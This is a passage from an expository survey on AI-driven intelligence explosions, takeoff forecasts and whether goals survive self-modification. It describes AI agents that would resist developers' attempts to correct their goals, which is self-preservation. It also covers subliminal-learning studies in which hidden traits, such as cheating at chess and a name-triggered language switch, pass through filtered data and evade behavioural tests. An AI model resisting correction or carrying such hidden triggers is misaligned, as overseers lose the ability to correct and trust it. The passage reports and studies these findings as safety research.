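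Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much training time would slow progress. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call training time one of two major obstacles, along with the fixed stock of chips for experiments. They expect both to slow progress, but think an explosion that overcame them could still produce dramatically more advanced systems within months.

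### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The loop could also run well but achieve less than expected, because it only requires AI to get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration "narrow" if this ability improves rapidly while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy do not. Improvements to algorithms are easy to check, as is much of the work in mathematics and coding, so these areas could all advance together while work that is harder to check lags behind.

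Faster gains in algorithmic efficiency will accelerate AI's broad ability only if each gain keeps improving that ability by enough. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last and always adds ten points to AI's score at optimising algorithms. The first doubling also adds eight points to its score at running a business, the second adds four, the third adds two, and so on, halving each time. However fast the doublings come, the business score never rises by more than 16 points in total.

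Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether AI able to do AI research would also succeed at many other things. Some found this self-evident. Others expected such AI to need costly data from each new field, or long series of experiments in which every result shapes the next. The resulting delay would give governments some time to respond, but it could end suddenly, because a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover how to learn from few examples, which would help it in every field.

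A "growth spurt" is an acceleration that ends when AI runs out of improvements to make in the part of the problem it is good at. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the computing used by that process three times, the total falls from 100 units to 75, 62.5 and 56.25. Overall efficiency rises by 33 per cent, then 20, then 11, and can never exceed twice its starting level. The spurt stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process as well.

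The loop can also slow or stop because there is little room left for improvement. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast on that chip. Other kinds of algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have far to go, but AI may be less useful there, because testing a new architecture takes much more compute than testing a faster way to run a model. Early on, an observer who saw only the rising pace could easily mistake a temporary spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion.

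### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case for scepticism. He argues against the strong claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will keep growing at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth would be too slow for most versions of this claim, since even doubling every two years takes 20 years to produce a thousandfold gain.

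Thorstad holds that such a claim starts out improbable and so needs strong evidence, which he thinks its defenders lack. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but designed a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the very start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

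He makes a similar objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, in which progress equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom gets runaway growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. To make this plausible, he imagined computers doubling in capacity every 18 months with constant effort, roughly in line with past trends. But the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

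Thorstad also uses the 18-fold rise as evidence that good ideas become harder to find. In drug research, productivity fell more steeply, from more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from who works on them.

This premise is well supported, but it doesn't settle the matter, because research effort also grows in the loop. In his own example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, at one doubling every two years, while research effort doubled about four times. That puts r at roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for the loop, since the effort included equipment as well as labour, and better chips did not themselves do the research. Still, ideas can get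 much harder to find without bringing r below 1. Forethought similarly argues that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing.

His argument from bottlenecks relies on Amdahl's law and on the suggestion that long-studied algorithms may already be close to the best possible. Recent progress counts against that suggestion. Developers have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, so there must have been much left to improve in 2019. It is unknown how much is left now.

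Thorstad's physical constraints affect some routes more than others. Transistors are about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Even so, the world's supply of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. That growth requires land, money and electricity, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. A loop that improved only software would avoid these limits, unless it needed more chips for its experiments.

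Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In newer data, scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index also rise by a roughly constant amount each time training compute doubles.

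Whether growth looks linear depends on the scale, however. In chess, each 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared the following year, is a candidate, though the ability to do longer tasks is not the same as intelligence. The loop depends on how much research a better model adds, which neither chess ratings nor time horizons measure directly.

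Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His case is therefore strongest against singular growth, or against machines that exceed people as much as people exceed mice, and much weaker against an explosion that fits a few years of progress into a few months and then slows down.

### Chollet on environments and linear progress

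François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in an essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky quoted and answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute.

Chollet starts from the premise that intelligence is always ability at particular problems in a particular environment. For example, he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also argues that most human ability is in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain would achieve little without a better environment. He thinks this explains why people with exceptional IQs do not have exceptional power. In his view, civilisation as a whole builds AI, and AI systems will be no more able than individual people to design something greater than themselves.

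In support, he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that this average includes worlds without any patterns, while the real world has many. His example is a rule for predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance of another head as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The rule starts with no knowledge of the coin and can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 per cent. A person is more general still, because they can also notice when heads and tails alternate.

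Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of a new environment, but he denies that it must need a lot, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go in three days. He also denies that the achievements of the cleverest people limit what machines can achieve. He argues that all human brains share one basic design, and that nobody could have predicted from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would walk on the Moon.

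Chollet's second premise is that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agrees that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving, but says that "no system exists in isolation" and expects bottlenecks to keep progress linear. His example is physics, which he judges to have advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years.

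Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially because people work around bottlenecks. This is a good reply to the claim that such systems always improve linearly, but it isn't evidence for an explosion, because steady exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, but blames human bureaucracies and expects a single unified AI to avoid their problems, though he offers no measurements to support this.

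Evidence from 2026 bears most directly on Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast but whose computers are no faster, and guesses that progress might go 50 times as fast. METR has since attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help, which suggests that a shortage of thinking had been holding the company back. But if Cotra is right that doubling the pace took about ten times as much research labour, other inputs were also holding it back, as Chollet would expect.

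Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also partly supports each side. It drew on half a century of published number theory, which fits Chollet's view that ability depends on what a civilisation has accumulated. But mathematicians already had that knowledge and had not found the proof, while a new kind of mind in the same environment helped find it within months.

### What divides the experts

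*When AI Builds AI* is based on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. According to Toner and colleagues, participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one now. One employee of a leading AI company described using AI tools to create about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

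The participants disagreed about where this would lead. Some expected AI to take over more of the research, making it ten times as productive, then a hundred, then a thousand. Others thought automation might continue but with each round of research yielding too little to drive the next. Still others expected the tasks left to humans to limit the pace of research, because AI would never master them or new ones would keep appearing.

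The underlying disagreement is about whether the tasks AI has already automated resemble the ones that remain. If they do, each success brings full automation closer. If AI has automated only tasks that are unusually easy to specify and score, rapid progress just means reaching the next obstacle sooner. In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could attribute this to limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer.

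Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away awkward evidence like this. The doubled pace at Anthropic, for example, fits all of these expectations, since they all predict rapid gains at first. The most informative evidence would come from the hardest parts of research, such as proposing ideas and setting its direction. But Toner and colleagues warn that AI may show little sign of progress on those until shortly before it can do the whole job.

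## How fast and how far a takeoff could go

If AI comes to do all of AI research, how long people have before it far surpasses them will depend on takeoff speed, the time AI takes to get from one stated level of ability to a higher one. Forecasters choose different levels, so their figures are often hard to compare. For example, AI might take three years to get from replacing programmers to surpassing everyone, even if the last part, from the level of the best human researcher, takes three months.

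### Two tests of speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used world economic output instead in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

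The tests can disagree about the same events. Suppose world output doubles between the start of 2030 and the start of 2034, as companies put better and better AI to work, and keeps growing at the same 19 per cent a year. In June 2035 a laboratory completes an AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. The AI rewrites its own software, and four days later it is far ahead of everyone. Output then doubles during 2036. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's test, because it lasted four days. It is slow by Christiano's, because output had doubled over four years before it doubled in one. Bostrom was asking how long people have to react once AI matches them, and Christiano was asking whether the economy will have changed visibly by then.

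### Sudden or gradual

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the speed and extent of takeoff in 2008 on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local jump, in which one AI project would go from unremarkable to unstoppable within weeks or hours. His main evidence was human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans have built cities. He inferred that a modest change in design had produced an enormous change in ability, and that an AI redesigning itself might find such changes one after another. He later framed the question economically, as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much a mind's thinking ability grows when it uses that ability to improve itself.

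Hanson thought ability comes from many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, more than any single team could produce. A project that led in one area would still have to trade for the rest, so the whole economy would speed up together. He thought this growth could still be fast, with the world economy perhaps one day doubling every few weeks or months. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether one project could leave all the others behind.

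Christiano disputed the lesson from evolution. He argued that natural selection rewarded survival and offspring, and for most of its history put little pressure on the ability to invent things. When that pressure came, ability rose quickly because many easy improvements remained. AI developers, however, have tried to make their systems useful from the start. He therefore expected that before any AI transformed the world, a slightly worse one would already have changed it a good deal. Yudkowsky replied that regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker systems from adding much to output, in which case there would be little economic warning.

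Christiano's picture fits AI research well so far. METR's figures imply that AI has raised Anthropic's pace about 1.7-fold while people still choose the projects, so AI has given substantial help well before fully replacing them. The wider economy looks more like Yudkowsky's picture, because AI can now prove famous theorems while world output is growing far more slowly than 19 per cent a year. But the jump Yudkowsky had in mind would come later, once AI needs no help, and neither observation covers that stage.

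### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, and with r above 1 it produces singular growth. Real improvement happens in rounds, because an AI has to finish a training run, a chip or a piece of software before the result can help with the next one. Ord shows that growth in rounds is singular only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total time to be finite, and the gains add up without limit. If either condition fails, ability stays finite at every date.

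The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on those computers, so they now think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes half a year. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

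Infinitely many rounds fit into the four years, and each doubles the speed, so the speed goes to infinity. The difficulty is that the tenth round would last about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes, and somebody would have to design and manufacture a new generation of chips in those two minutes.

Rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter without infinitely many of them fitting into a finite time. If the first round took a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, their length would approach zero, but a thousand rounds would take about seven and a half years and a million about fourteen. The total time has no upper limit as the number of rounds grows.

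Now fix every round at six months and make the gains extravagant. Let efficiency start at 2, and let each round square it.

| Time from start | Solomonoff's computers, speed | Fixed six-month rounds, efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 |
| 2 years | 2 | 65,536 |
| 3 years | 4 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3½ years | 8 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| 4 years | infinite | about 10⁷⁷ |

The process with fixed rounds grows much faster than an exponential, and it is very far ahead until the final moments. But it never becomes infinite, because only eight rounds fit into four years and each multiplies one finite number by another. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero. The eighth round contains 128 doublings, or one every day and a half on average, though they all come at once when the round ends. A process that gained only one unit per round could become infinite if its rounds shortened quickly enough.

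Growth can also outrun every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time in a model that has no rounds. Suppose each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, A, because each learns a little from the others. A then grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

If a laboratory's monthly growth rose from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, it would be accelerating, but this would not be a sign of singular growth. According to Ord, no finite series of measurements could settle the question without strong assumptions about what comes afterwards, because both conditions concern the whole future course of the loop.

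### Finite growth at machine speed

Generation times probably can't shrink below some minimum. The quickest loop, rewriting the software around a model, can take seconds, but developing a successor to the process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon, since each improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He finds it plausible that progress would start as exponential growth at a human pace, speed up as AI took over the work and rounds got shorter, settle into a much faster exponential once rounds could shrink no further, and finally level off.

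Even if AI research stopped accelerating, a takeoff could still be fast in human terms, and unsafe. A laboratory that became ten times as fast and stayed at that speed would fit five years of progress, at the old rate, into each six-month generation of AI. In the two years that a law might take to pass, AI would go through four generations and 20 years of progress. Mathematically, this is a modest case, because the growth curve keeps its old shape and only runs faster.

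### What forecasters expect

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, consider what happens once AI can do all AI research, assuming the stock of chips stays fixed from then on. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. They measure years of progress at the recent pace, which combines gains from software and chips.

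They got these figures by drawing uncertain inputs at random many times. Besides r, the inputs were the initial boost from automation, which they put at 2 to 32 times the old pace of software progress, and the room left for improvement, which they put at a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. They estimated the remaining room by asking people how far software might surpass the brain's efficiency. In an online discussion, one of the two later agreed that this estimate was much more uncertain than the simulation allowed, which would raise the chance of a really dramatic explosion.

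The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of a takeoff in 2027. Its current model, introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), has three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally improves itself without human help. Whether progress in the last stage accelerates on a fixed stock of chips depends largely on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If taste improves too slowly, the intelligence explosion dies out and further progress requires more hardware.

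In December 2025 the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take no more than three. By superintelligence he meant an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task, by twice as much as those humans outperform the median professional. The forecasting model he used had produced figures of 26 and 43 per cent. He raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's work on hardware and in the rest of the economy.

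In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added retraining time to their model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Earlier versions had let software improvements take effect without time for retraining, and the correction made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that the model still left out other steps that have to happen one after another, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between automated coding and an AI as good as the top experts at nearly everything.

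The August update also includes a simple method for estimating when coding will be fully automated. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their normal speed. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that coding would be fully automated at a speedup of about 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put full automation in the spring of 2028. If the gain were doubling every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction, the date would be late 2027.

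METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasters' minds. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI-driven part of the acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems and no human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

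These forecasts have moved by years in both directions. The group's April 2025 model put fully automated coding in 2027 or 2028, and its replacement that December put it in 2032. That shift came mostly from changes to the modelling and less from new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's own median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) traced part of this instability to the assumption about whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, which alone could move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The August update partly addressed this objection by adding methods based on programmers' speed and on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. However, the forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and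 they admit that they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already held.

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) gives a better than 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to train its own successor with no human involved, and 30 per cent for 2027. He described such an AI to Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, as one that could carry out the instruction "Make a better version of yourself" entirely alone. His forecast does not include a takeoff speed.

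Clark bases his forecast on how quickly AI has mastered the routine parts of research. On a test of reproducing the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. Agents did less well at giving small open models the further training that companies normally do, scoring 25 to 28 per cent compared with 51 for human teams. He did not expect full automation sooner, because AI had not yet shown much creativity. The Riemann proof, six months later, weakens that reason, but Epoch AI's test of inventing training methods still supports it. Clark co-founded a company that is pursuing this goal, so his forecast deserves somewhat less weight. But the forecast is definite, and if 2028 ends without such an AI, he will conclude that present methods have a fundamental deficiency that people must invent a way round.

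In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

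Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers had seen earlier objections fail firsthand. But believers are also more likely to join such companies, and academic culture rewards criticism, so the split reflects the two settings as much as it reflects AI. The sample was also not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are also old for this field. One participant guessed that AI might need another five doublings to manage 40-hour tasks. A little over a year later, METR's figure is 27 hours, most of the way to 40.

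Recent forecasting results give some reason to take the faster forecasts seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, with superforecasters furthest off. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. People were still doing much of the research during this period, so these results only test forecasts of the approach to a takeoff, and nobody has a track record of forecasting the takeoff itself.

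### Where growth levels off

Jones's equation has no ceiling, whatever the value of r. To make progress stop, a modeller has to add a term, as in the logistic curve:

growth rate = k × (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when A is far below K. The growth rate is 99 per cent of k when A is 1 per cent of K, and falls to half of k when A reaches half of K. Measurements from the early part of the curve are therefore almost no help in estimating the ceiling.

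Ord lists several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. The lowest might be a shortage of training data for some kinds of skill, or a flaw in the AI that starts the process. The next is the best neural network anyone could build, which may fall well short of the best possible algorithm, followed by the best silicon chip, which may fall well short of what physics permits. The energy of one star is also a limit, because reaching others takes a long time. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict every chaotic system. Two intelligence explosions might therefore stop at very different levels of intelligence, and neither need come close to omniscience.

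A higher limit on efficiency gains may add little to the time needed to reach it. In the calculation based on the average of three AI fields, efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden's lower estimate of the limit, a millionfold gain, is about 20 doublings, which would take just under 19 months. Their upper estimate is about 53 doublings, and the extra 33 would add little more than two days. That is hardly credible, and the result depends heavily on the minimum time a doubling can take. If no doubling could take less than a week, reaching the lower limit would take about 20 months and the higher one about 27.

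A measure of ability can also become infinite while the ability itself remains finite. The AI Futures Project expects METR's time horizon to become infinite eventually, because it thinks AI will outperform people at tasks of every length. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the test. An AI with an infinite horizon might still be poor at learning from a few examples, and another AI might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

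### Software alone, or chips and the economy too

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes takeoffs by how much of the supply chain AI improves. In a software explosion, AI finds better algorithms for existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it builds the chips as well, and eventually runs the factories, mines and power stations.

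A software explosion can start first because each round of improvement is short. Broader explosions would probably start more gradually but could eventually become very fast, even if a software explosion never happened or soon levelled off. Davidson and colleagues think effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra chips, could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. They also expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many.

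A takeoff could therefore come in two bursts. Better software would first take AI some way past human ability. Progress would then slow, because the software had little room left to improve or there were too few chips for experiments, until AI-designed factories began producing more chips. The length of the pause would depend on how fast AI could build things. In the August forecasts, Halstead judged a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely once AI's work on hardware is counted, because more chips would restart a stalled software loop.

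Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast under Christiano's test also depends on which kind comes first. A full-stack takeoff would probably count as slow, because building factories and power stations on a huge scale would raise world output for years. A software takeoff could finish inside a few data centres before the economy had grown much.

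## Whether goals survive self-modification

A takeoff could put dozens of generations of AI between the last system that people designed and the most capable one. Even if the early systems had the goals their developers intended, the later ones might not. An AI could change its goals by accident when it rewrote itself or trained a successor. It could also perfectly preserve goals that its developers had got wrong.

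### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to keep their goals from changing. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, and a version of itself with different goals would usually do less to achieve the current ones. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

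Bostrom later listed goal preservation, along with survival and acquiring resources, among the subgoals that help with almost any final goal. He also argued that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. If both claims are right, a capable AI would protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one. For example, if developers wanted a robot to play good chess but accidentally gave it the goal of winning at any cost, it would resist their attempts to correct that goal.

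As an exception, an agent may agree to change its goals when doing so serves its present goals better than refusing. A very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. The argument for goal preservation also assumes that the agent has settled goals and understands what threatens them. It gives the agent a reason to preserve its goals but doesn't explain how to do so.

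### Trusting a smarter successor

A weak chess player can be sure that the world champion will beat her without knowing which moves the champion will play. If she could predict every move, she could play just as well. An AI that designs a more intelligent successor likewise can't predict everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as the successor's goals and how it makes decisions.

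In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that share its goals and its way of making decisions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes a strict form of trust, in which the first agent proves that whatever its successors conclude will be true. One reason to want proof is that an AI might change itself many times. If it made a billion changes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, it should expect about a thousand corruptions.

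Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and the same rule. The difficulty then arises as follows:

1. The agent must prove from T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It cannot list the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will act only after proving from T that the action is safe.
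3. So it needs to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", and it has to justify this step within T.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, says that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S.
5. If the agent could take this step for every statement S, T would therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2, and its proofs would be worthless.

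The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor's own successor would have to be weaker still. If an agent started with a hundred extra axioms, each stating that the system without it is reliable, and one was used up per generation, none would be left after a hundred generations.

The obstacle shows only that a particular kind of agent could not give a general proof of safety for an equally strong reasoner, not that a successor would be unsafe or have different goals. The agent could still check the successor's proofs one at a time, as Lean did with the Riemann proof, but only while it is still there to do so. An agent that acts on strong evidence, as people do, doesn't need a general proof, but it has to accept some chance of error at each change.

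### Ways round the obstacle

A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* proposes a simpler rule. The first agent would check only that its successor acts on proofs from T and passes the same restriction on to its own successors. It would no longer have to prove that T is reliable, because its designers would have assumed this. But no later agent could improve its basic logic. Another commenter, in *Seeking Collaborators*, similarly suggests keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed while the rest becomes very powerful. That might make safety easier to argue for, but it gives up unrestricted self-improvement.

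Logicians have also found systems in which an agent can trust an unlimited chain of successors, but too much trust creates a different problem. Suppose an agent must press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. If the agent can prove that its successor will press the button, it doesn't need to press it now. Each successor can reason the same way, so none of them ever presses it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

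Probability offers a more promising approach. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later estimates. It is far too slow to run in practice, and an agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not trust its later actions. Unsigned working notes in Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extend a 2025 result about actions. They find that an agent's error in predicting its own best future choice adds to the final error but does not multiply it. The agent must still learn to reduce that error to zero, whatever changes it makes to itself.

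### Goals that nobody wrote down

All this work assumes that the agent can state its goals exactly. A trained model's goals, if it has any, are spread across billions of weights. Developers specify how training scores the model, but the model may learn to pursue something that merely correlated with a high score.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) describes an AI that learned to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest required a key, and the AI was rewarded only for opening chests. In training, chests always outnumbered keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless. An AI like this could copy its training score into a successor exactly, and the successor might still learn to value something else. To pass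 on its actual goals, it would first have to find them in its own weights.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A company that uses AI to build AI may train a new model on text written by an old one, after filtering out anything undesirable. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that filtering may not be enough. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a properly formatted list of numbers, then trained a "student" that began as a copy of the same original model on the rest. The student often picked up the preference for owls without being told to. They called this subliminal learning, and found that misaligned behaviour could pass to a student in the same way.

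van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, and each student trained on 10,000 that passed the filter. One student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a control student that trained on an ordinary model's data. The numbers gave almost nothing away. A simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.5.

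This probably happens because teacher and student start with the same weights. Training the teacher to have a preference for owls shifts its weights, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to write the same numbers shifts its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that most of the signal is in the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly stops the transfer.

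The effect varied in van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments. One of three models, Ministral, showed almost none of it, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the instructions given before a conversation. In one setup, a student named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time under the instructions it had trained with and 12.9 per cent without them, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

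Teacher models can pass on worrying traits as well as harmless animal preferences. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a chess game that a model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The teacher tried to cheat in every game. Students trained on its number sequences tried in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained on data that contained no names or French, yet it answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. Such a hidden rule is closer to what people fear from a misaligned AI, which might behave well until a particular opportunity arose. But some of these transfers needed unusually rich training data, which included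 the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens as well as the tokens it chose.

A model can even acquire a trait from the scores it receives. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge with a hidden preference scored unrelated text written by a student model, and the student acquired the preference from the scores. The study detected no transfer when the judge was a different model.

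A company that repeatedly trains the same model keeps the shared weights on which the effect mostly depends. A larger successor usually starts from new weights, which should weaken the effect but does not rule it out. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

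### Ten generations of owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested a longer chain. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, trained a second student on the first student's numbers, and continued for ten generations. Each student started as a fresh copy of the original model. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first students in 55.6 per cent, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers.

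When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default instructions, the tenth-generation student stopped mentioning owls. But its internal activity still leaned in the direction that owl training had pushed the teachers. Adding the student's own shift to an untouched model's activity made that model mention owls, even without the instructions. A developer who ran only the behavioural test would have concluded that the trait was gone.

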